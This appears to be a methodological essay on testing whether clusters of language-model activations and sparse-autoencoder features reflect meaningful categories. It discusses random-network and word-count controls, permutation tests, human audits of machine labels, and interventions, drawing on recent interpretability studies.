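Word counts treat "ferry" and "boat" as unrelated. Static word embeddings fix this by giving each word the same vector in every context, with related words close together. Averaging the vectors in a passage gives a control that reflects word meanings but ignores word order. The network's own embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors before any other layer acts, is a convenient source of these vectors. If later layers score higher than this control, they must have added something by combining words, which supports claim (b) more strongly than beating word counts does. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a probe on the embedding layer was right 54.5% of the time, almost exactly the same as word counts.

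A separate text-embedding model may also represent meaning, so if its clusters agree with the labels equally well, that isn't evidence against claim (b). It does show that the agreement isn't specific to the network under study, which matters for claim (d), that one clustering method is better than another. Someone who recommends a new way to group texts by SAE features should show that it beats clustering ordinary text embeddings.

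A more sophisticated control isn't always stronger. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions by the kind of thinking they require, such as recalling or analysing. Its probes were right about 90% of the time, compared with 73% for predictions from word counts, 62% for predictions from sentence embeddings, and 16.7% for chance. Using only the embeddings as a control would have put the network's advantage at about 28 percentage points instead of about 17.

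In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) linked each prompt to its nearest neighbours in SAE activations and looked for communities in the resulting graph. These communities matched the prompts' languages more reliably than clusters from standard methods did, which supports claims (a) and (d). They chose language because it is easy to verify, but that also means the result can't support claim (b), since short character sequences would probably identify the languages almost perfectly.

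### The same network with random weights

The remaining control runs the same texts through the same architecture with random weights. Whatever agreement is left comes from the tokens, their order and the architecture, since the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used this control to test how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with four alternatives:

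- **Everything random.** They replaced all weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
- **Random layers, trained embeddings.** They did the same but kept the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back.
- **Before training.** They used Pythia's published weights from step 0.
- **Noise as input.** They kept the trained model but replaced each token's vector with fresh noise at every occurrence, so the same word never looked the same twice.

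For 100 features sampled from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature from the passages where it fired most strongly. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature had fired on those tokens. The feature's score was high if these judgements were accurate.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the score curves for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Random networks did relatively worse at the smallest size. For two of the sizes, Heap and colleagues also trained the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million and got similar results.

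The features themselves differed between trained and untrained networks. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fired on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, simulation equipment and running shoes. Such a feature is easy to explain because it fires on a single word regardless of meaning. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features fired on many tokens but still had accurate explanations. In random networks, features remained limited to one or a few tokens.

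### Why random networks keep the words

A random layer scrambles the same input in the same way every time, so if "ferry" always enters as the same vector, it leaves in a recognisable form. Suppose an activation is a combination of a few directions, *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* contains their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which has the same strengths along new directions that an SAE can look for instead. The noise control supports this explanation, because scores fell to near chance when words no longer had consistent vectors, even though the other weights were trained.

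Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, which seemed to make the data sparser in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments. Heap and colleagues do not settle whether random networks mainly preserve structure in the text or add structure of their own.

Heap and colleagues scored explanations of single features, so their results don't show how well clusters from a random network would match labels. That probably depends on how the researcher clusters the features. If the token vectors are random, nothing makes the vectors for "trainers" and "tennis" point in similar directions, so clustering by decoder vector should find few meaningful groups. But the two words occur in the same texts, so features for them will fire on the same texts even in a random network. Clustering features that fire together, as Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues did, could therefore produce sensible topics from a network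 that has learned nothing, so this method needs the random-network control more than clustering by decoder vector does.

Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs on trained models find more than SAEs on random ones. They claim only that these average scores don't show it. They tested only Pythia models, and earlier studies that they cite did find differences, one in single-layer language models and another in models trained on chess games.

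### Later studies with random baselines

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a measure that does separate trained networks from untrained ones. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 from different random starts and checked how often each feature reappeared. About half of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs. When they repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features this stable fell sharply, although explanations of the features could still score highly. A researcher could therefore discard features that don't recur before clustering the rest. This might not remove features that track surface properties of the text, since a feature that follows email length could recur as reliably as one that follows anger.

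Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

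That version is less random than it sounds. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some learned direction. Two random directions in a space this large almost never have a similarity above 0.1. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62. A fully frozen SAE is the better control for claim (d) because it measures how much of a score comes from having tens of thousands of features to choose from.

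*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of emotion processing in a dead fish, turns the random-network control into a significance test. The test repeats the whole analysis on networks with random weights and calculates the p-value as for shuffled labels. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. The paper compares the trained language model BERT with 100 random versions of it. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not score significantly higher than on the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech scored significantly higher only at the middle layers.

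Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers tests whether the trained layers add anything to the embeddings, whereas randomising the whole network tests whether training contributed at all. In Pythia-160m, the embeddings of place names alone predicted about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. This fell to about 38% after random layers, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better.

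A network trained on something else can also serve as a control. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, studied small networks that each solve one equation from physics. They compared each with 5 untrained networks and at least 15 trained on other equations, and counted a result only if it exceeded 95% of these. A probe on the network trained on the Burgers equation, which describes simple fluid flow, explained 66% of the variation in one of the equation's terms, against a threshold of 8%. An ordinary shuffle test was useless because every concept passed it, since shuffling destroyed the smoothness of the solutions. For a claim that training a language model on court rulings created clusters of legal topics, the natural control is the same model before that training.

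### Shuffling labels within text groups

Two clusterings can have the same score but group different passages correctly, so comparing scores may miss what the network adds. A within-group permutation test looks for it directly. It adapts the restricted shuffles described earlier, in which labels move only among similar items:

1. Cluster the passages by their words alone. Call this partition *T*.
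2. Calculate the mutual information between the network's clusters and the labels inside each group of *T*, and average the results in proportion to group size. This is *I(C;L|T)*, the agreement that remains once the text group is known.
3. Shuffle the labels inside each group, keeping passages from the same document together, and calculate the average again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. Subtract the mean shuffled value from the real one, and calculate the p-value as in an ordinary permutation test.

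Consider again the 100 passages about law and chemistry. The clusters and labels match for 80 of them, which gives 0.278 bits. Suppose that word counts divide the passages into two groups of 50, one with mostly legal vocabulary and one with mostly chemical vocabulary:

| | Cluster 1, law | Cluster 1, chemistry | Cluster 2, law | Cluster 2, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal vocabulary | 35 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
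| Chemical vocabulary | 5 | 5 | 5 | 35 |

Inside each group, the clusters give 0.087 bits about the labels. Shuffling within groups gives 0.017 bits on average, so the excess is about 0.07 bits. Only about one shuffle in 860 reaches 0.087. The text groups therefore don't explain all of the agreement, but the remainder is much smaller than the original 0.278 bits.

You can instead shuffle within groups and recalculate the score for the whole table. The shuffled tables would average about 0.10 bits, which suggests an excess of 0.18. This comparison is a valid test of whether *T* explains everything, but the excess overstates *I(C;L|T)*, because a cluster gives more information about the label when you don't already know the text group.

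### Two ways the test misleads

*T* may miss wording that the clusters and labeller both use. Suppose the passages differ in some property of their wording, such as legal phrasing, and that the clusters, the labels and *T* each detect it correctly 88.7% of the time, with independent errors. This produces exactly the table above. The network then contributes nothing beyond the wording, yet the test finds a significant excess because *T* measures the wording imperfectly.

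Using more text groups, or combining words with length and character sequences, makes this less likely. But smaller groups leave fewer labels to shuffle, and if every passage has its own group, no shuffling is possible. A researcher should therefore try increasingly detailed versions of *T* and see whether the excess keeps shrinking.

Controlling for *T* may also remove real signal. If every law passage contains legal vocabulary and every chemistry passage contains chemical vocabulary, *T* can match the topics perfectly. With an accurate labeller, all labels in a group are then the same, so shuffling them changes nothing and the excess is 0. The network might still be able to recognise the topic without the usual words, so an excess of 0 fails to support claim (b) but doesn't refute it. To settle this, the researcher needs texts whose vocabulary doesn't indicate their category.

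### Changing the texts

A researcher can get such texts by rewriting the existing ones. The researcher keeps the k-means centres from the original passages, assigns each rewritten passage to the nearest centre, and counts how many stay in the same cluster. The researcher should also run this test on the word-count clustering. If rewriting moves many passages to a different word-count cluster but few to a different network cluster, the network's clusters depend on more than the words counted.

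Goudarzi and colleagues requested different methods for the same problem, and also tried two paraphrases of each of their 50 problems. In seven of eight models, changing the method moved solutions to other clusters, while paraphrasing mostly didn't. They required at least 50% of problems to have methods in different clusters, and at least 70% of paraphrases to stay in the original cluster. These thresholds aren't directly comparable, because the first counts problems and the second counts paraphrases. If each paraphrase independently had a 30% chance of moving, 51% of problems would have at least one that moved.

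They also paraphrased the problems but clustered activations from the solutions. A reworded problem can lead to nearly the same solution, so the text that produced the clustered activations may hardly have changed. For claim (b), the researcher should paraphrase the text whose activations they cluster.

Translation removes more of the original wording. A Finnish passage contains almost none of the words used by a word-count clustering fitted on English, so if the network's clusters still match the topics, the match can't depend on English vocabulary. But if they no longer match, the reason is hard to determine, because activations also reflect the language of the text, as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found. Subtracting each language's average activation before assigning clusters should reduce this problem.

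The most demanding test uses passages whose vocabulary points to the wrong category. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) built such a set of requests to an AI assistant to test whether activations show what a request needs: outside information, a calculation, or an action that changes something. One request says that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The report's title suggests looking up live stock levels, but the answer is in the request.

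GPT-5 wrote the candidate requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the intended answers. Choo and colleagues kept 220 requests on which the two models agreed and which passed checks for ambiguity and naturalness. They trained probes on 1,600 ordinary requests and compared the probes with classifiers that used words, character sequences or E5 text embeddings. On the 220 misleading requests, the probes for all four language models beat the best classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points.

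This is good evidence that the activations contain more than those controls could extract. The size of the gap is less certain, because the selection removed requests that Claude Sonnet 5 had misread. If language models tend to misread the same requests, the remaining ones were easier for the probes, but not necessarily for a classifier that counts words. The probes also learned from labelled examples, whereas a clustering of the same activations, made without labels, might group the requests by their misleading words.

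A researcher testing clusters of law and chemistry passages could write one passage about a patent dispute over a catalyst, full of chemical terms, and another about a chemistry experiment, using words such as "trial", "charge" and "bond". The researcher knows the intended category of each passage, so they can check the clusters and the labeller separately. If the clusters and the labeller both put the patent dispute under chemistry, both make the same mistake, and the researcher can count how often this happens.

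## Checking with human labels, other labellers and interventions

Ordinary texts, unlike passages written for a test, have no known category, so a person has to read and label them. A few hundred human labels can give estimates of the clusters' validity, *I(C;Y)*, and the shared-bias term, *I(C;L|Y)*, neither of which can be estimated from the clusters and machine labels alone.

### What a sample of human labels settles

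Consider again the table in which clusters and labels agree on 800 of 1,000 passages about law and chemistry. Five explanations fit it equally well, but they differ in what a person would find by reading the passages:

| Explanation | Agreeing passages on which both are wrong | Disagreeing passages on which the cluster is right |
|---|---|---|
| The clusters are perfect | 0% | 100% |
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 1.6% | 50% |
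| The labels are perfect | 0% | 0% |
| Equally accurate, errors correlated at 0.375 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Both follow length, which is unrelated to topic | 50% | 50% |

To turn the readings into estimates, let *n_ij* be the number of passages in cluster *i* with label *j*. The person reads *m_ij* of them, chosen at random, and puts *m_ijy* in category *y*. The estimated number that truly belong to *y* is then

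$$\hat n_{ijy}=n_{ij}\,\frac{m_{ijy}}{m_{ij}}$$

These estimates fill a three-way table of clusters, labels and true categories, from which the researcher can calculate both quantities.

Suppose the person reads 40 passages from each of the four cells. In each agreeing cell, 5 of the 40 belong to the other topic, and each disagreeing cell splits evenly between the two topics. Scaling these counts up to the whole collection gives 100 mistakes shared by the clusters and labels, and 800 passages that the clusters get right. The clusters' validity is 0.278 bits and the shared-bias term is 0.087 bits, as in the fourth explanation. Without the scaling, the clusters would seem to be right only 69% of the time, because disagreeing passages make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the collection.

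These 160 readings still leave a lot of uncertainty. Finding 10 shared mistakes among 80 agreeing passages gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 22%, or 55 to 170 shared mistakes in the collection.

Twenty clusters and ten categories would make 200 cells, too many to sample separately. The researcher can instead find the most common label in each cluster, count items with that label as agreeing, and sample both agreeing and disagreeing items from each cluster.

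### Why the agreeing items need checking

If people read only the disagreements, they will miss every mistake that the clusters and labels share, because shared mistakes show up as agreements. Suppose the clusters and labels are each right on 800 of the 1,000 passages and their errors correlate at 0.39, the average Kohli found between language models. They agree on 805 passages and are both wrong on 102 of these. A researcher who corrects the 195 disagreements and trusts the rest will conclude that the clusters are right on 902 passages instead of 800, and that their validity is 0.54 bits instead of 0.278.

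If the errors were independent, the clusters and labels would agree on 680 passages and both be wrong on 40 of them, or 5.9%. With a correlation of 0.39, 12.7% of the agreements would be wrong. To tell these cases apart, a person needs to check about 100 agreeing passages. Suppose the person checks 106, and the researcher concludes that the errors are correlated if the shared answer is wrong on at least 11. This test finds a correlation 4.8% of the time when the errors are independent, and 81% of the time when the correlation is 0.39. These rates assume that the passages are a random sample from a large collection and that the person makes no mistakes.

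It also ignores the number of agreements. A count of 805 already rules out independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. Independent errors could produce 805 agreements if both sources were right about 89% of the time, but then only 1.5% of the agreeing passages would be wrong. That is the highest share independent errors allow when the two topics are equally common and mistakes are evenly split. The researcher can therefore test for shared mistakes by reading only 23 of the agreeing passages and checking whether two or more are wrong. This test would give a false alarm 4.6% of the time if errors were independent, and would detect the 0.39 correlation 81% of the time.

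Such a small test is sensitive to human error. If the reader misjudges 5% of passages at random, the false alarm rate rises from 4.6% to 43%. A second reader should therefore reread the passages that looked wrong, mixed with others so that the second reader doesn't know which is which.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a set of cybersecurity tasks, shows how to check labels when two rounds of labelling agree. A language model checked the task materials for inconsistencies twice, and its results matched for 1,400 tasks. Reviewers then read 90 of these without seeing either result. The sample included extra tasks from categories where the model had reported a problem. The reviewers changed two labels, which is 2.2% of the sample but only 0.85% of the 1,400 tasks after reweighting, because both errors came from a category with 149 tasks. They found no errors among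 40 tasks labelled as consistent, but an error rate of up to 7% could easily produce that result, so the paper is right not to present 0.85% as an upper limit.

A researcher can make a similar mistake by checking only the items that the labeller assigned to the category of interest. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to decide which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work. Nearly all the postings it flagged were remote, so the usual check of flagged postings would have found few errors. But the model missed 55% of the remote postings, and when similar jobs were compared, the missed ones paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was almost 40% too small. The missed postings were about twice as long as the others and often mentioned remote work far down. If clusters had followed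 posting length, the model's mistakes would therefore have been spread very unevenly across them.

An error rate measured on whatever texts are at hand can also be misleading. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends estimating a labeller's error rates from a random sample in which each item's chance of selection is known, because mistakes may be more common in some kinds of content than others. For clusters, this means using a sample that covers all of them.

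### How people should read the items

The reader should see neither the cluster nor the machine's label. Other information may influence people too. In Farahat's study, one reader's decisions about which jobs were remote tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, a difference he calls suggestive but not conclusive. But removing every sentence that mentioned pay also removed the evidence of remote work from 6 to 12% of postings.

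Some items have no clear answer. Among the items on which their models disagreed most, Zhang and Martinez found published human labels that were hard to judge right or wrong. So readers should be able to answer "unclear", and the researcher can calculate the results twice, counting unclear items first as correct and then as mistakes. If 5 more of the 80 agreeing passages had been unclear, the estimated number of shared mistakes would have ranged from 100 to 150. Dropping the unclear items would hide this range.

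People's mistakes may not be independent of the machines' either. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for known human error rates, but it assumes that the person's mistakes are conditionally independent of the language model's. If people also tend to read long emails as angry, they will confirm the mistakes that the clusters and the labeller share, so the audit will miss them. Kohli's figures for effective votes suggest that people share some mistakes, though fewer than language models do.

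Starting from a machine's answer makes this worse, because the person may keep some of its mistakes. In Farahat's audit, the AI model Claude did the first reading, which saves time, and Farahat then made or reconciled every decision. For an attribute like anger, asking the customers themselves would be better than having anyone read their emails.

### What a second labeller adds

If the score stays the same with a second labeller, it doesn't depend on how the two labellers differ, but it may still depend on anything they have in common.

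*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examines a method that looks for social bias in attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. The models had to say, for example, whether men or women were more trustworthy. A set of written rules labelled a response "unfair" if it chose a group and "fair" if it declined. The main results held under a second set of rules, but both sets used the same list of refusal phrases and the same rule for responses that open with a group's name. Alam concludes that their agreement shows that the results are robust to one design choice, not that the two sets of rules are independent.

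An earlier version of the opening rule wrongly scored 15 refusals as unfair, including one that began by saying that rich people are not inherently more intelligent. Any other labeller using the same rule would have made the same mistakes, so comparing the two sets of labels would not have revealed them.

Reading the responses revealed such mistakes. Alam labelled 120 of them without seeing the labels the rules had assigned, and the two sets of labels matched on 87%. The rules used only the first 250 characters of a response, and agreement was 91% for responses within that limit but 70% for longer ones. Since one person did all the reading, these figures don't show how often people would disagree with each other.

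Labellers can be ranked by how much they share with the clustered network, from most to least. This order is reasoned rather than measured:

| Labeller | What it shares with the clustered network |
|---|---|
| The same model | Its weights, so its answers depend on the same kind of activations |
| Another model from its family | Much of its training text and design |
| Another company's model | Probably much of its training text |
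| A keyword rule | The wording of the items, but no training |
| A person | The text of the items, but no training |
| Metadata recorded without reading the text | Possibly nothing except the item itself |

The steps between the first three may be small, since Kohli found that errors were almost as correlated between developers as within them. A keyword rule is a poor choice for testing claim (b), that the network represents the attribute beyond surface wording, because clusters that reflect only vocabulary will agree with the rule.

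Independent metadata can still be wrong. Farahat first compared the model's labels with a field in which employers state whether a job is remote. Of the postings that the model seemed to wrongly flag as remote, 86% were remote according to their own text, so the employer's field was wrong for those postings.

### Two measurements without a text label

Researchers can also avoid labellers by comparing clusters with another measurement of the network. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) clustered 780,000 tokens in context by their susceptibilities. A susceptibility estimates how one part of a model would respond if a token became slightly more common in a given context. The team calculated it by varying the weights around their trained values and measuring how that part's effect on the overall loss changed together with the loss on that token. This gave 32 numbers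 per token in Pythia-14M, a very small language model.

Of 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching feature from sparse autoencoders. A feature counted as a match if, in at least 80% of the contexts checked, it was more active on the cluster's tokens than at about 90% of nearby positions. Claude Opus 4.5 named the clusters, but the matching didn't use the names, so a labeller's bias can't explain the result.

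This is close to comparing two measurements of one network, but the features came from Pythia-70M, a larger model in the same family, because nobody had published suitable features for Pythia-14M. The two models were trained on the same text and use the same tokenizer. Those shared inputs could produce many of the matches, especially since some clusters consist almost entirely of one token, such as "be" after "to". A feature that fires on every "be" would match that cluster without representing anything about grammar.

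Gordon and colleagues checked that matching features rarely fired on other clusters, usually less than 5% of the time. That makes chance an unlikely explanation for the matches, but a feature that simply detects the token "be" would also pass, because most other clusters contain other tokens. A harder test would be whether the features distinguish different roles of the same token, as the clusters do when they separate the asterisk that means multiplication from the one that marks italics. As another control, one could repeat the comparison with features from a randomly initialised Pythia-70M, since Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tend to respond to single tokens.

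Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the 50.8%. They put each token in at most one cluster, but several features can be active on a token at once, so even two accurate methods wouldn't match one to one.

### NeuroCogMap

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) combine clustering, language-model descriptions, human checks and interventions. They ran question-and-answer pairs through three models and recorded how strongly each SAE feature fired in each sentence of the answers. They then grouped features with similar activity, and a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, described each group from its keywords, its source datasets and examples on which it fired strongly.

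For Gemma 2 2B, they tried 10 to 300 groups in steps of ten and chose the number *k* with the highest score:

$$C(k)=0.4\,\text{Gap}(k)+0.3\,Q(k)+0.3\,[1-R(k)]$$

Gap measures clustering quality from the activations, *Q* is the language model's rating of the descriptions, and *R* measures how many descriptions overlap, also with the language model's help. All three are rescaled from 0 to 1. The score peaked at 270 groups.

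Sixty percent of the score therefore depends on a language model's rating of how well it can describe the groups. For any given *k*, though, the activations alone determine which features are grouped together. Sun and colleagues say they used the ratings only to choose the level of detail, not to validate the groups. That is reasonable, but later tests that use the same descriptions are biased in the groups' favour, because the search selected for groups that the language model could describe.

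Sun and colleagues tested how well the groups' descriptions predicted the groups' activity on 40 held-out datasets. For each example, an embedding model picked the ten groups whose descriptions matched best, and GPT-OSS-20B estimated how likely each group was to be active. The descriptions predicted real activity better than those from random clusterings, individual neurons or keywords alone. In the two larger models, the correlations between estimated and real activity were 0.21 and 0.27, against 0.15 and 0.17 for the best alternatives.

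New data don't remove a shared bias, though. If a group fires on long emails and GPT-OSS-20B tends to label long emails as angry, the model can wrongly describe the group as responding to anger and still predict correctly when the group will fire.

In the human audit, three annotators judged 60 of the descriptions. By majority, they passed 52 outright and 4 in part, failed 2, and reached no decision on the other 2. They saw the descriptions and the examples on which the groups fired most strongly, but not the automatic scores, so they were judging whether each description fitted those examples. They didn't have to write a description without help, pick the right one from several, or look at examples on which the group didn't fire. Like Farahat's check of flagged postings, the audit can't show what a description misses.

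The same annotators also labelled 570 model responses for failures such as false answers and social bias, without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority label matched the automatic one exactly for 73% of the responses. Agreement was 91% for failures to refuse harmful requests and 62% for social bias. For false answers, it rose from 61% to 94% when Sun and colleagues merged categories and left out 47 of the 150 responses as unclear. These checks avoid the circularity better than the audit of descriptions, but they test the labels of responses rather than the groups themselves.

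Sun and colleagues also suppressed groups and measured how much less likely the model became to answer correctly on tasks that test a related ability, such as causal reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the most closely related group lowered the probability of each correct token to about a third of its former value on average, compared with about 84% for unrelated groups. When they suppressed the groups linked to whole abilities, three of the six comparisons in the two larger models were not statistically significant.

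This test comes closest to avoiding circularity, because the answers come from existing datasets and no language model judges the outcome. It is also the only one of the three that directly tests claim (c), that the network uses the clusters. But the related groups had an advantage. About a quarter of the score used to select them came from earlier interventions on the same abilities, and Sun and colleagues don't say that they used new examples for the final test. Selection also favoured strongly active groups. The method subtracts each feature at its highest recorded strength, so suppressing these groups may have changed the activations more. A better control would have been unrelated groups whose suppression changed the activations by the same amount.

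In another intervention, Sun and colleagues strengthened a group and checked whether the model's answers moved towards the group's description. They measured the similarity between text embeddings of the answers and the description, and kept the best result from several strengths. This is weaker evidence than the suppression test because it again relies on text-based judgements and selects for high scores.

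They also used the groups to predict brain activity in ten people making a series of choices, another test that involves no text labeller. The average correlation was 0.355, but ordinary language-model representations reached 0.344, so the result is weak evidence for the groups in particular.

### Designing an intervention test

Alam's study shows how easily an intervention can seem to work. He switched off ten attention heads that the method had linked to bias, then did the same with ten random sets from the same layers for comparison. One Qwen model gave unfair responses 76% of the time with all its heads on. With random sets switched off, the figure ranged from 64% to 100%, so a researcher who used only one random control could have reached very different conclusions depending on the set. None of the sets chosen by the method reduced unfairness in a usable test.

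One set did appear to reduce it by 13 percentage points in a Llama model, but the intervention had damaged the model's ability to answer, making 31% of its responses impossible to classify.

A failed intervention shows little unless the same test can detect a real effect. Alam therefore switched off the heads that the method had linked to fair responses. Refusals consistently turned into unfair answers in both models, so the test could detect effects of that size.

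Another problem with the original method is that it used the same labeller to choose the heads and to judge the result of removing them. Asking it different questions at the two steps doesn't solve this, because the labeller can make the same mistakes on both. A researcher who picks a cluster because a language model labels its members angry shouldn't ask the same model whether suppressing the cluster makes the replies calmer.

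Changing the texts is sometimes more informative than changing the network. In Qwen, the bias scores of Alam's heads had a correlation of −0.95 with their scores for response length, and several further checks also suggested that the heads followed length. He then used four prompts that produced responses of very different lengths. Within each prompt, the heads' activity had a correlation with length of between −0.68 and +0.22, but a correlation with the unfair label of between 0.39 and 0.78, so the heads didn't simply follow length.

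The heads could have been responding to group names rather than to unfairness. Among the short responses, the unfair ones almost always named a group and the fair ones almost never did, partly because the rules defined an unfair response that way.

Similarly, if the clusters of customer emails match length, the researcher has good reason to suspect length, but still needs long calm emails and short angry ones to find out. To test claim (c), the researcher can take emails of equal length and shift their activations from the centre of the "angry" cluster towards the centre of the "calm" one. The researcher should then measure something no labeller judges, such as the probability that the network starts its reply with "sorry". At least ten shifts of the same size in other directions would show how much that probability changes when the shift is not towards "calm".

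## Reading a high or a low score

Nobody seems to have run all of these checks on a single clustering, so readers of a published score have to work out which checks are missing and what conclusions the others support. The examples below are two low scores, which their authors interpret differently, and a higher one.

### Mathematics problems and their topics

In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) clustered mathematics problems to decide which ones a model should train on together. They ran each problem and its solution through Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and recorded the average and maximum strength of the model's SAE features. To these 960 numbers they added 26 measurements of the text, such as its length and its share of digits. They then used k-means to sort the problems into ten clusters. Compared with the dataset's topic labels, the clusters had an NMI of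 0.088, an ARI of 0.039 and a purity of 0.11. Purity is the share of items that have their cluster's most common label.

Purity and ARI are hard to interpret because ten clusters can't match a long list of topics one to one. If there were 100 equally common topics and each cluster contained exactly ten of them, purity would be only 0.10 and ARI only 0.167, but NMI would be 0.667. The real NMI is far lower, so the match is poor, though still better than chance, which would give an NMI below 0.01 for 100 topics and tens of thousands of problems.

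The topic labels probably came from a language model. *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) sorted its problems into a tree of topics using the method of *Omni-MATH* (2024), in which GPT-4o chose the topics. Some *Omni-MATH* problems belong to several topics, so a single label can leave out other correct topics.

Jing and colleagues conclude that the clusters and topics describe different aspects of a problem. They suggest that a cluster can mix topics while its problems share a format, solution style or difficulty. This is plausible, but they don't score the clusters against any of these attributes. They also don't cluster the text alone or use a network with random weights for comparison. Because text length was one of the inputs, differences in length between clusters aren't evidence about the network.

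The clusters may follow topic more closely than the score indicates. An agent based on GPT-5.4 named the clusters, and six of the ten names refer to calculus, integration or limits. Scoring the clusters against broader branches of the topic tree would show whether they follow these broader topics.

### What would have counted against the authors' reading

It is hard to think of a score that would have counted against Jing and colleagues' view that the clusters are meaningful. A high score would have shown that the clusters recover topics, and they took a low score as a sign that the clusters capture something other than topics.

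They could have tested their interpretation by naming the other attribute in advance. Difficulty is a good candidate because the dataset includes difficulty ratings, and *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes could read difficulty from models' activations on these problems. They would cluster the SAE features without the 26 text measurements and score the clusters against bands of difficulty. As a control, they would cluster the text measurements alone and score those clusters the same way. If the SAE clusters matched difficulty no better than the control did, the interpretation would fail for difficulty. GPT-4o also produced the difficulty ratings, though, so people should check a sample of them.

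Jing and colleagues have separate evidence that the clusters are useful for training. Drawing each batch mainly from one cluster barely raised average accuracy on six benchmarks, from 49.5% to 49.8%. Also ordering the problems from easy to hard raised accuracy to 52.5%, compared with 50.9% for ordering alone. About a third of that 1.6-point gain comes from one extra problem solved on AIME24, a benchmark of 30 problems. Grouping by length or by text embeddings might have worked just as well.

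They also call the clusters "functional regions" of the model. This amounts to claim (c), that the network uses the clusters, and testing it would require intervening on the activations. From the topic scores, we can conclude at most that these ten clusters don't reproduce these topic labels. The network might still represent topics in directions that k-means gave little weight.

### Five causes of a low score

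The four causes that Peel and colleagues listed for networks also apply to activations. They treated errors in the recorded attribute as one way for the other causes to arise. When a language model supplies the labels, errors deserve a place of their own because people can check for them directly. A different check separates each cause:

- **The activations don't reflect the attribute.** Before clustering, run the shuffle test on the activations' distances from their label-group averages. If the real labels do no better than shuffled ones, and a probe also fails, the attribute is probably missing from these activations.
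- **The clusters follow a different attribute.** Name that attribute, then score the clusters against it on new items.
- **The activations don't form groups.** They may vary continuously instead. Compare the clusters' stability across random starts with their stability on artificial data that has the same averages and correlations but no groups.
- **The clustering worked badly.** Try another algorithm, distance measure or number of clusters on the same activations. It also helps to include a division that any good method should find, for example by translating half of the problems into French.
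- **The labels are wrong.** Have people label a sample and calculate the AMI between their labels and the machine's. If it is 0.5, even clusters that match the human labels perfectly will score only 0.5 against the machine's.

A score can have several causes at once. In the mathematics example, the better-than-chance score suggests that the features, or the text measurements added to them, reflect topic to some extent. The other four causes remain possible.

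### Words and human categories

No language model produced the labels for the second low score. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three psychology studies from the 1970s in which people judged how well words such as "robin" fitted categories such as "bird". The resulting dataset has 1,049 items in 34 categories. Bolik and colleagues used these categories in their comparison of SAE feature sets with the original activations.

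Their scores depend heavily on the layer. The scores were weak only when they used each word's input embedding, before any layer had processed it. AMI was then between 0.06 and 0.12 for the embeddings and between 0.003 and 0.098 for the corresponding SAE sets. When they put each word in a sentence such as "This is a robin" and took the best layer of each model, the activations scored between 0.30 and 0.49 and the SAE sets between 0.22 and 0.47.

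Bolik and colleagues used the human categories to choose the best layer, which raises the score slightly. With about 1,000 words, chance couldn't produce an AMI of 0.4, but it could determine which of two scores is higher when they are as close as 0.471 and 0.463, the best results for the smallest Gemma 3 model. The SAE sets had the lower peak in 31 of 35 comparisons, which is good evidence against the version of claim (d) that SAE sets recover human categories better than the original activations do.

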